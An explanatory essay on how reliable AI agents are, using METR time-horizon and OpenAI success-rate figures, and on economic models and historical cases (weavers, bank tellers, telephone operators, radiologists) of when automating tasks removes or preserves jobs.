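METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of what agents can do. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The 50 per cent *time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent can keep working.

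An employer who wants to drop the checker should care more about higher success rates. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures from METR's data as they stood in October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
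| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The 80 per cent horizon is a tenth to a quarter as long as the 50 per cent one. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon more than doubled, while the 80 per cent horizon grew by less than half. These figures are rough, since the plausible range for Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours. They also leave out the strongest models of late 2026.

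METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve for Mythos Preview gives a horizon of about three and a half minutes at 99 per cent success and about 15 seconds at one error in 800. These figures are extrapolations rather than measurements, but they show how far a model with a 17-hour headline horizon can be from the reliability an employer might need to drop a checker.

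If an agent's failures are purely random, every result needs checking, but if they are concentrated in certain tasks, an employer could hand over the tasks it always gets right unchecked, provided the employer could tell in advance which those were. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of a set of tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

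This practical question is related to a technical dispute about METR's curve. Zhao recounts that Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent has a constant risk of failure per minute of task length, just as a radioactive atom has a constant risk of decay. The 80 per cent horizon would then be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, but the measured gap is wider. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the curve can't establish this, because if some tasks are much harder for the agent than others, a constant or even rising risk within each task can produce exactly the same curve.

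Running each task more than once helps show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. An agent that succeeds at random half the time will succeed twice in a row on 25 per cent of tasks, while one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others will do so on 50 per cent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's (2026) finding that repeated runs of a task in METR's data all gave the same result 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent if failures were independent. This is encouraging for partial automation, although employers can't use it to recognise beforehand which tasks an agent will reliably solve.

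Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. They measured whether each agent gave consistent results, handled small changes such as a reworded instruction, and could predict when it was likely to fail. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably, but these measures improved only a little. *AutoLab* (2026), which tested agents on research and engineering tasks, also found that capability and reliability are related but distinct.

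However, Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that fails every time gets the top score for consistent outcomes. An agent whose success rate rises from 60 to 90 per cent has become much more useful, even if its remaining failures are as hard to predict as before. Their finding matters most for employers who want to skip checking only when the agent is confident. The study dates from February 2026, before the current models.

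Measurements from real work are newer and generally lower than METR's. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI estimated its agents' success rate without human intervention in October 2026 at 46 per cent for delegated tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, and 35 per cent for those that would take four to eight hours. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

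Success also depends on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on the training of a model, but failed at about 75 per cent of those that involved writing complex code to run one. A manager who knows this can, at least for now, delegate the monitoring to agents but not the coding.

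In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares these internal figures with forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam calculates that at 80 per cent success, extrapolating from the same models' benchmark scores gives a horizon 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed, which Naam's figures put at about 12 minutes. Some of the gap may come from researchers giving agents tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

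### Whether reliability is only a short delay

These thresholds might not protect anyone for long. METR currently estimates that the 50 per cent horizon has been doubling about every 129 days, and says the trend at 80 per cent is very similar. At that rate, if the 80 per cent horizon is four to ten times shorter, it would reach today's 50 per cent horizon in roughly 9 to 14 months. Models would then succeed four times out of five at tasks that today's models complete half the time.

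People who follow the field closely have underestimated its speed. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the best 50 per cent horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis.

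Developers can also train for reliability directly. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes a model that was trained on short examples and then given eight attempts at each task. It solved 24 tasks at least once, but 15 of those only once or twice. Training on longer examples mostly turned such lucky successes into repeatable ones.

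The length of the delay depends on the threshold and on which trend continues. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could do a three-hour task about 80 per cent of the time. To fail at it only once in 800 attempts, a model would need a horizon about 700 times longer, if the curve relating success to task length kept its shape. That is nine or ten doublings, which would take a little over three years. The delay would be longer on OpenAI's internal figures, in which failures on two-to-four-hour tasks fell from 77 to 54 per cent between March and October. At the same proportional rate, they would take about ten years to reach one in 800. Both calculations extrapolate a long way from a short trend, and OpenAI's researchers changed which tasks they delegated during those months, so part of their improvement may come from better choices.

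A horizon that doubles steadily may not mean steady progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI models than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress has also been fastest on work that a computer can score. When METR updated its tests in November 2026, it asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

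The objection is strongest for tasks where mistakes are cheap. If an error costs $100 and a check costs $10, dropping a checker who catches 80 per cent of errors saves money once the machine is wrong less than one time in eight. Agents have already reached that level on many short tasks. Tasks where errors cost thousands of dollars will take longer, and those where errors cost millions will take longer still, so machines will become reliable enough at different times for different tasks.

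Faster progress in AI also doesn't remove the need to prove that a system is reliable. Suppose an employer wants 2,400 correct results in a row before removing the checker. A system that approves card payments could produce them in a morning. For a task that takes a person three hours to do and an hour to check, the same test would take one expert more than a year, and a new model may arrive before the test is finished.

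## Why automating tasks can leave the job in place

Even when a machine does a task reliably enough to need no checker, the employer may still need the person who used to do it. That person usually has other tasks, and some of them may go badly if somebody else, or a machine, does the others. Exposure scores ignore this dependence between tasks, but several economists published models of it in 2026. Their models explain how an occupation can lose tasks without losing workers, though some also show how a job could shrink by much more than its exposure score suggests.

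### What it costs to split a job

The tasks that make up a job are its *bundle*. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue that labour markets price whole jobs rather than tasks, so the effect of AI depends on how much it costs to take a task out of the bundle. A bundle is weak if splitting it is cheap and strong if splitting it is expensive. In their model, a job has two tasks, one of which AI can do. The employer can keep the job whole and have AI assist the worker with that task, or split the job so that AI does that task on its own and a person does only the other one.

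Suppose each case involves two tasks, and a worker who earns $60 an hour spends 30 minutes on each, so a case costs $60. If the employer has AI assist the worker, the first task takes 15 minutes and the case costs $45. If the employer splits the job instead, AI does the first task for $2 and the worker does the second for $30, but the worker also has to catch up on what has already happened in the case. Splitting is cheaper only if catching up takes less than 13 minutes. Even if the AI were free, the limit would be only 15 minutes, so cheaper AI would not lead the employer to split a job in which catching up takes 20 minutes.

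When a job's tasks are weakly bundled, AI takes over the task it can do and the job narrows. Garicano and colleagues find that machines then replace labour in the usual way, unless lower prices attract many more buyers. Workers in strongly bundled jobs continue to sell the whole service and keep a larger share of what customers pay for it.

Some workers may still lose their jobs even when a strong bundle protects the role. In the example, the AI assistant reduces the work on each case from 60 minutes to 45. If it improved enough to cut the first task to 5 minutes, each case would take 35 minutes. The same number of cases would then need 42 per cent fewer hours than without the assistant, even though nobody had split the job.

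### Why some jobs are hard to split

In *The task is not the job*, published in his newsletter Silicon Continent, Luis Garicano explains why automating tasks can leave the job in place. One reason is that tasks often share a context, and an employer can't tell in advance which of them a customer will need. A call about a routine bug may turn out to be about a much bigger problem with the account. His co-author Yanhui Wu spent time with a Chinese customer-service company that had used a specialised AI model for two years. The company still needed people to recognise what callers left unsaid and to stop disputes from reaching social media. A senior manager there said that switching between AI and people would take too much coordination.

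Doing one task can also make a worker better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient and studied the medical record reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. Clients and regulators often want one person to answer for the whole result. If a person signs a document that AI drafted and the document turns out to be wrong, their contributions are hard to separate, so holding one person responsible for everything is simpler.

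Garicano's example of a weak bundle is the travel agent. Customers could search for flights and buy tickets online without losing much, and the number of American travel agents is now more than 60 per cent below its peak in the dot-com years. Accountants are his example of a strong bundle. They interpret tax law for particular clients and sign audits that banks rely on. Frey and Osborne put accountants' probability of automation at 94 per cent, but the United States still has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects that number to grow by 5 per cent by 2034. Bookkeeping clerks, who record transactions and reconcile accounts, have a weak bundle, and the bureau expects their number to fall by 6 per cent over the same decade.

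These examples fit the theory, but Garicano chose them after the outcomes were known or the bureau had forecast them, and the bureau's forecasts can be badly wrong, as they were for telemarketers. He also points out that average pay at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025, and attributes the rise to agents who moved into planning expensive trips. Some of that rise could have come from lower-paid booking staff leaving.

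A better test would measure how hard a job is to split before it is automated, perhaps by timing how long a colleague needs to take over a half-finished case. According to the summary of a July 2026 talk, Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), there is little good research on which bundles of tasks will survive. Garicano does not think unpredictable work is enough to protect a job. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy reports his example of a front-desk receptionist, whose visitors all want something different but who may still lose the job to a kiosk because the work isn't mentally difficult.

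### When one bad task spoils the result

Some work is acceptable only if every part of it goes well. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Michael Kremer modelled such work in 1993 and named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

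*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The value of the result depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, so doing one task half as well halves that value. When a machine takes over a task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

In a simplified case, a job has four tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day that the worker spends on it. Without a machine, each task gets a quarter of the day and output is $0.25^4$, or about 0.0039. Now a machine does two of the tasks with quality $m$, and the worker spends half the day on each of the other two. Output becomes

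$$m^2 \times 0.5^2$$

This is more than 0.0039 whenever $m$ is above 0.125. The machine therefore only has to be more than half as good as the worker was, because the worker is now twice as good at the remaining tasks.

The next table extends the case to other numbers of tasks and gives output as a multiple of what the worker produced alone:

| Tasks the machine does | Machine quality 0.125 | Machine quality 0.25 | Machine quality 0.5 |
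|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Two | 1.0 | 4.0 | 16 |
| Three | 0.5 | 4.0 | 32 |
| All four | 0.06 | 1.0 | 16 |

A machine with a quality of 0.5 is twice as good as the worker was at each task when doing all of them. But a worker who spends the whole day on the last task does it with a quality of 1, so giving that task to the machine would halve output. A machine that beats people on a test can therefore still be worth less to the employer than a person when automating the last task would mean replacing them.

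Automating several tasks together may also be profitable when automating only one is not. Suppose that the machine's quality is 0.25 and that using it costs 1.4 times the value of the original output for each task. Automating one task adds 1.37 times that value, so it loses money, but automating two adds 3 times that value and costs 2.8 times. An employer who evaluated the tasks one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was worth automating.

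If a technology can do two of the four tasks, the worker in the model still works a full day and is worth more than before. The job's exposure score would be 50 per cent, which can be misread as meaning that the employer needs half as much labour. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. They also show that workers' income can rise under partial automation.

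That conclusion depends on customers wanting the extra quality. If the old quality was good enough, a machine as good as the worker could do two tasks while the worker still spent a quarter of the day on each of the others. Output would stay the same, half the worker's day would be free, and the exposure score would be exactly right. The conclusion also depends on how much extra time improves quality. If quality rose only with the square root of the time spent, automating two tasks would raise output only if the machine were more than 71 per cent as good as the worker had been, rather than more than half as good.

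The model fits a lawyer who can use the time saved on document review to work out a better strategy. It fits much less well for a clerk who copies figures between forms, because a correctly copied figure can't be improved.

### Why a machine might do the tasks it is bad at

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, people keep the tasks that machines do badly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, explain why an employer might hand over those tasks too. They divide work into steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step or have AI do it and check the result. The employer can also let AI do several steps in a row and have a person check only the last, which is called an AI chain. A data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses it, writes a report and presents the findings could leave the middle three steps to AI and check only the report.

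If a check takes $t$ minutes, the AI succeeds at each step with probability $q_i$, and it tries again until the whole chain succeeds, the expected human time is

$$\frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n}$$

Each added step lowers the chance that the chain succeeds, but it doesn't add another check. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps (the minutes are added here for illustration):

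| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI once | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 95% |
| Second | 6 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 30% |
| Third | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 90% |

If the employer chooses the method that takes the least human time for each step separately, a person does the first two steps and AI does the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes of human time. If AI does all three as a chain, it succeeds in about one attempt in four, but a person spends only 4 minutes checking each attempt, so the total averages 15.6 minutes. The second step goes to AI even though a person does it better, because keeping a person there would break the chain.

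Chaining can also make exposure scores too low. The three steps take 39 minutes by hand. Deciding separately for each step whether to use AI saves 9 per cent of that time, while chaining saves 60 per cent. AI fails at the second step 70 per cent of the time, but someone who therefore counted that step as safe for people would badly underestimate how much work the employer could remove.

The saving depends on the person spotting every failure from the final result alone. If the person caught only 80 per cent of failures, about 37 per cent of the results accepted from the three-step chain would be wrong, compared with about 2 per cent if AI did only the third step. The model also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last, which is doubtful for agents because repeated runs of the same task in METR's data usually gave the same result. Chains therefore make most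 sense where a person or a program can check the end product thoroughly, as with software that has to pass a set of tests.

The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues describe four steps, two easier for AI and two harder. If easy and hard steps alternate, the employer does best without AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the work takes about 24 minutes. In an earlier draft, they compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does the background reading, examples and slides in one block before the class, so AI could do them together. A tutor mixes the same activities with questions to the student, which makes them harder to hand over to AI.

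Better AI may therefore have little effect on a job for years and then take over several tasks at once. In one of the paper's examples, AI quality runs from 0 to 1. The employer uses no AI below 0.5, uses it for a single step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and chains two steps together above that. If radiology works like this, the ten years in which radiologists kept nearly all their work are a poor guide to what the next improvement in the software will do.

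So far, people seem to use AI for short chains of consecutive steps. Demirer and colleagues combined the O*NET task lists with Anthropic's data on how people used its chatbot Claude. AI did an average of 1.45 consecutive steps in occupations and 1.16 in business processes that practitioners had documented. Both figures are higher than random ordering would produce. A task was also about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely than similar tasks to be done by AI if AI did the task just before or after it.

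The evidence that scattered tasks discourage automation is mixed. The pattern appears in the business processes but not in the occupations, where a language model estimated the order of the tasks. The findings are also only correlations, and the data on what people use AI for come from a 2025 index, which predates the agents of late 2026.

### More code than software

Programmers are a good test of these models because AI now writes so much of their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But developers ordered to produce twice as many changes can split the same work into smaller ones, so the doubling may overstate how much more useful work they did.

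A separate study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match.

The gap suggests that something other than writing code limits how much software gets released. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the changes, make them work with the rest of the system and fix what users complain about. As a rough calculation, if coding took 36 per cent of the time needed for a release and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by 30 per cent. That share is plausible, although more activity isn't the same as faster coding, and some of the new code may belong to projects that nobody has released yet.

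Forecasts of job loss depend heavily on whether an employer measures software releases or coding activity. If the gains are per developer, a company that wanted the same amount of software as before would need about 23 per cent fewer developers to release it. A forecast based on coding activity would put the reduction at 64 per cent.

The studies are better evidence for a bottleneck than for the focus mechanism. If programmers had used the time they saved to make much better products, one might expect more downloads. Perhaps they spent the time writing even more code, or perhaps the products did improve but competed for the same users, who have limited time to try new software.

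A bottleneck in reviewing and testing may not last. If agents become able to write, test and release a change with one human check at the end, those steps would form a chain, as Demirer and colleagues use the term. The number of releases could then start to catch up quickly with the amount of code, and the 30 per cent figure would be a poor guide to how many programmers companies need.

### How employers can redraw jobs

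Employers decide which tasks make up a job, and they can regroup them. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models this choice. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an employer who adds simple tasks to an expert's job pays expert wages for them. But if someone else does the simple tasks, that person has to reconstruct what the expert already knows. In the model, employers set the boundaries of jobs where the extra wages balance this extra work.

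Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board during a lecture. A cleaner would do it for less, but the class would have to wait while the professor found one and explained what to do. In their three-task example, the cost of each job is the skill it requires multiplied by the time it takes, including time spent handing work on. Giving the first two tasks to one worker and the third to another costs 18, while hiring three specialists costs 18.5. If handing work on took no time, the three specialists would cost 9 and the two workers 16.

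In that example, AI could break up a job without doing any of its tasks. Language models are good at summarising, so they could speed up handovers by writing summaries for the next person, which would weaken the reason for keeping the tasks in one job. AI can also make jobs broader. When it reduces the skill needed for some tasks, employers can combine them in one job more cheaply. Demirer and colleagues make no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower. Gans finds that automation tends to split a job when the machine has a standard interface that anyone can use, and can widen the job when operating the machine requires the worker's own knowledge of the case.

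In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where AI reads the radiology images. The hospital could combine consulting with other doctors and overseeing the software in one broad clinical job, or it could have a senior doctor do the consulting and hire a specialist to monitor the model. A study that assumed the job description had not changed would miss most of what happened to the people involved.

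Freelance work provides some early evidence because clients can buy a single task or any combination. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares what people do with ChatGPT with the jobs that clients advertise. The results fit simple substitution in 43 of the 63 categories of freelance work, meaning that a category's share of advertisements fell if it was relatively common in ChatGPT use and rose if it was relatively uncommon. Advertisements for content writing, which is easy to buy separately, fell more than twice as fast as advertisements overall between early 2023 and early 2025. The share for video and animation grew by about a third.

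The other 20 categories went against the pattern, and six of them gained share even though people used ChatGPT relatively often for that work. Advertisements that involved AI asked for slightly more tasks on average, and for combinations that clients had rarely requested before generative AI. Their fixed budgets were about 52 per cent higher than those of other projects in the same category and month. This shows that clients are combining tasks in new ways, but it doesn't show that AI made the same freelancers better off, because clients who ask for AI skills may have had bigger projects to begin with, and freelancers may not be paid the advertised budget.

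Automating some of a job's tasks changes its pay as well as its content. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect depends on whether the remaining tasks require more or less expertise. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine entries, the clerk is left with unusual cases and talking to clients. Fewer people qualify for that work, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software instead takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment can rise while wages fall. Garicano worries about a version of this second outcome in which AI removes one task after another until only a "shell" of the job is left. Many people could do what remains, so pay would fall even if the job title survived.

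### Who does the last ten per cent

Gans shows that a strong bundle can protect the most expert job while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears. Suppose a senior lawyer advises clients and a junior lawyer reviews documents for the case. If only the senior lawyer knows the case well enough to direct an AI system and judge its results, the review becomes part of the senior job. That job is now broader and perhaps better paid, and the firm no longer needs the junior lawyer. A study that covered only senior lawyers would miss the loss of the junior job.

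The loss may also affect the supply of senior workers later. Garicano describes junior jobs as a trade in which beginners do dull work for low pay and get training in return. If AI does the dull work for almost nothing, beginners have nothing to offer in exchange for training. He expects universities to take over some of the training, or graduates to start paying for internships. Employment has already fallen among young software developers, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, though the cause is disputed.

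Even where part of a job can't be automated, that part may not employ many people. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job", and suggested that this remainder could expand to fill the day. To keep the same number of people working the same hours, the remaining work would have to grow tenfold. Clients could buy ten times as many cases, each case could get ten times as much human attention, or there could be two and a half times as many cases with four times the attention. A lawyer might well spend four times as long on a client's strategy if document review cost nothing. A bookkeeping clerk seems less likely to spend four times as long on each unusual invoice, so clerks' jobs would depend almost entirely on how many more customers a lower price brought in.

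## When cheaper work leads to more jobs, and when to fewer

A tool that lets each worker produce more has two opposite effects on employment. Each unit of output takes less labour, but it also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more. Economists measure this response by the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives a simple rule from this. Suppose that competition keeps the price of a product equal to the wages it takes to make it. If output per worker rises by a factor $A$, the price falls to $1/A$ of what it was. With a constant elasticity $\varepsilon$, customers then buy $A^{\varepsilon}$ times as much, and each unit needs $1/A$ of the labour, so

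$$\frac{\text{new employment}}{\text{old employment}} = A^{\varepsilon-1}$$

If each worker produces 50 per cent more, $A$ is 1.5 and the price falls by a third. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 84 per cent more and employment rises by 22 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy only 22 per cent more and employment falls by 18 per cent. At an elasticity of 1, employment stays the same. In this model the whole price goes to wages, so employment rises and falls with customers' total spending.

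The rule holds only if the employer passes the saving on to buyers through a lower price. If the employer kept the old price and took the saving as profit, sales would not rise, and employment would fall by a third however elastic demand was.

This result also depends on labour being the whole cost. If wages make up 40 per cent of the price, the same improvement cuts the price by only 13 per cent. Employment then falls by 17 per cent even at an elasticity of 1.5, and jobs are added only if the elasticity is above about 2.8. Bessen's model also assumes that no rival product is getting cheaper and that every extra unit still needs some human work.

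### How cloth first added jobs and then cut them

Power looms eventually removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but the number of factory weavers grew during the nineteenth century (Bessen 2015, *Toil and Technology*). Late in the century, weavers' wages also rose sharply compared with other workers', because each weaver now had to coordinate several looms. In the American cotton industry, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold over the century and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies roughly three times as many workers. Growth in population and income also increased demand. The count of factory weavers excludes people who had woven at home.

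In the twentieth century the same industry kept getting more productive but lost nearly all its workers. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports caused some of the losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts about 13,900 operators of weaving and knitting machines.

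Bessen's explanation is that the elasticity of demand fell. His estimates, which he calls very rough, show the same pattern in three industries:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The formula implies that a 10 per cent rise in output per worker would have increased cotton employment by about 11 per cent in 1810 and reduced it by about 9 per cent in 1995.

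Demand became less elastic because people ran out of good uses for more cloth. Bessen takes this idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that buyers value the same material differently for different purposes. A first set of clothes is worth a high price, while curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. A price cut therefore makes many new uses affordable when cloth is expensive, but adds little to demand once cloth is cheap and people have bought nearly all they want.

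An invented example shows how employment rises and then falls. Suppose a product has 100 possible uses, with values spread evenly between $0 and $100, and a worker earns $100 a day.

| Output per worker per day | Price | Uses bought | Elasticity at that price | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | $80 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | $50 | 50 | 1 | 25 |
| 5 | $20 | 80 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 10 | $10 | 90 | 0.11 | 9 |

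The technology does not change at the turning point. Jobs increase while the price falls from $80 to $50 and decrease after that, so someone who studied only the first period would conclude that automation creates jobs in this industry and would fail to predict the later losses.

### Bank tellers, cash machines and phones

Cash machines are probably the most cited example of automation that did not eliminate an occupation. American banks first installed them in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. Bessen reports that a branch in the average urban market needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 per cent. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time selling financial products.

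The growth in branches nearly offset the fall in tellers per branch. With 43 per cent more branches and 35 per cent fewer tellers in each, urban branches would have had about 7 per cent fewer tellers in total, which corresponds to an elasticity of roughly 0.8. Even that estimate may be too high, because Congress removed most of the barriers to opening branches across state lines in 1994, and banks would have opened some of the new branches without cash machines.

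National counts look better for tellers. Fortune (2026) describes their employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, while the University of Michigan puts it at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. The number of full-time tellers alone rose from 274,000 in 2000 to 342,000 in 2007, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED data series *Employed full time*.

The number of tellers then fell steeply. There were 339,200 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, which is 43 per cent below the 600,000 for 2010. The bureau expects a further fall of 13 per cent by 2035. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the fall since 2010 at nearly 30 per cent, so the counts differ, but it also reports that job postings dropped by almost two thirds.

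The bureau largely blames the loss of tellers' jobs on online banking, such as depositing a cheque by phone. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but phones gave customers less reason to visit them. Bessen's formula can't predict this kind of loss, because it assumes that no close substitute is improving. A forecast based only on cash machines would have missed it too. In 2019 Brookings, a Washington think tank, still presented tellers as an occupation that had survived mobile banking. For radiologists, the equivalent danger would be a cheap blood test that made a common scan unnecessary, however well AI reads the scan.

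### Operators whom more customers could not save

Telephone operators once connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in the late 1880s, and AT&T, the company that ran most of the American network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had changed to dialling by 1940. After a city changed, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent and did not recover.

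Weavers still had to tend the better looms, so making more cloth gave them more work. Operators didn't gain work from additional local calls, because the new machine completed those calls without them. They were left with long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. Feigenbaum and Gross found that dialling had only modest effects on prices and the quality of service, so customers also had little reason to make many more calls.

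Elevator operators are the extreme case. Theirs is the only occupation in the 1950 census whose disappearance Bessen attributes mainly to automation. Once passengers press the buttons themselves, a new office tower needs lifts but no operators, so demand for lifts no longer affects how many operators are employed.

The national number of telephone operators rose for decades after 1919, even though cities that changed to dialling lost most of their young operators. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) gives totals of about 178,000 in 1920 and 342,000 in the middle of the century. The number grew because telephone use was spreading quickly and AT&T was slow to convert its exchanges. Only 32 per cent of its telephones had dials in 1930, and 60 per cent in 1940. By 1984 only 40,000 operators were left, and by 2019 the telecommunications industry employed 1,460.

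In 1964, when the number of telephone operators had already been falling for years, the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested that the decline might be nearly over. She thought that "in the foreseeable future no machines will be devised" to handle the variety of calls operators still dealt with. AT&T's first permanent electronic switching system went into service the next year.

AT&T converted its last exchange, on an island off California, in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes the long delay partly to the many other activities that depended on operators, including billing, equipment and customer service. The company had to redesign these before automatic switching became profitable. It became profitable first in big cities, where manual switchboards could not handle the number of possible connections. Ten subscribers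 can form 45 pairs, but 10,000 can form about 50 million. Price's account gives more weight to the rise in wages after the First World War. In both accounts, employers needed telephone operators for decades after the invention that replaced them, as they did elevator operators.

### When hospitals gave up film

Radiologists already became much more productive in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital, where productivity rose by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT within a year of the change. If the number of scans had stayed fixed, the hospital would have needed about a fifth fewer radiologist hours for X-rays and about half as many for CT, but it laid off no radiologists.

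Doctors ordered more scans instead. In the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients grew by 60 per cent from 2000 to 2008, and visits to doctors did not increase nearly enough to explain it. The fee did not fall, but the median wait for an X-ray report dropped from 76 hours to 38 for patients discharged from emergency departments, and from 84 to 35 for those admitted. A result that arrives after three days is of little use in an emergency, so faster reports made some scans worth ordering for the first time. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common.

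A 60 per cent rise in scans would leave radiologists with 26 per cent more work if their productivity rose by 27 per cent, but 19 per cent less if it rose by 98 per cent. These estimates are only a rough guide because they combine data from one Canadian hospital with data on all American imaging. Scanners were also getting faster in those years, so digital images don't account for all the growth.

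St George's Hospital in London, which went digital in 2003, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Reports per radiologist rose by 18 per cent, according to Health Imaging's *PACS powers productivity improvements*. The radiology staff grew from 32 to 37 over the study period, and the average time to report an X-ray fell from 6.8 days to 5, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study quantifies report turnaround and productivity improvements under PACS*. If the productivity and staffing figures refer to the same group of staff, the department produced about a third more reports.

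### How many more scans could there be?

Recent growth in scanning could offset a moderate improvement in reading speed. DAMO RADAR cut reading time by 30.7 per cent in its developers' test. If all reading became that much faster, the number of scans would have to rise by 44 per cent to keep radiologists' total reading hours the same. Complex scans in Britain have been growing by 5.9 per cent a year, and at that rate the increase would take between six and seven years. Existing shortages would absorb some of the saving sooner. If software instead read nine tenths of scans without a radiologist, the number of scans would have to rise tenfold, which would take about 40 years at the same rate.

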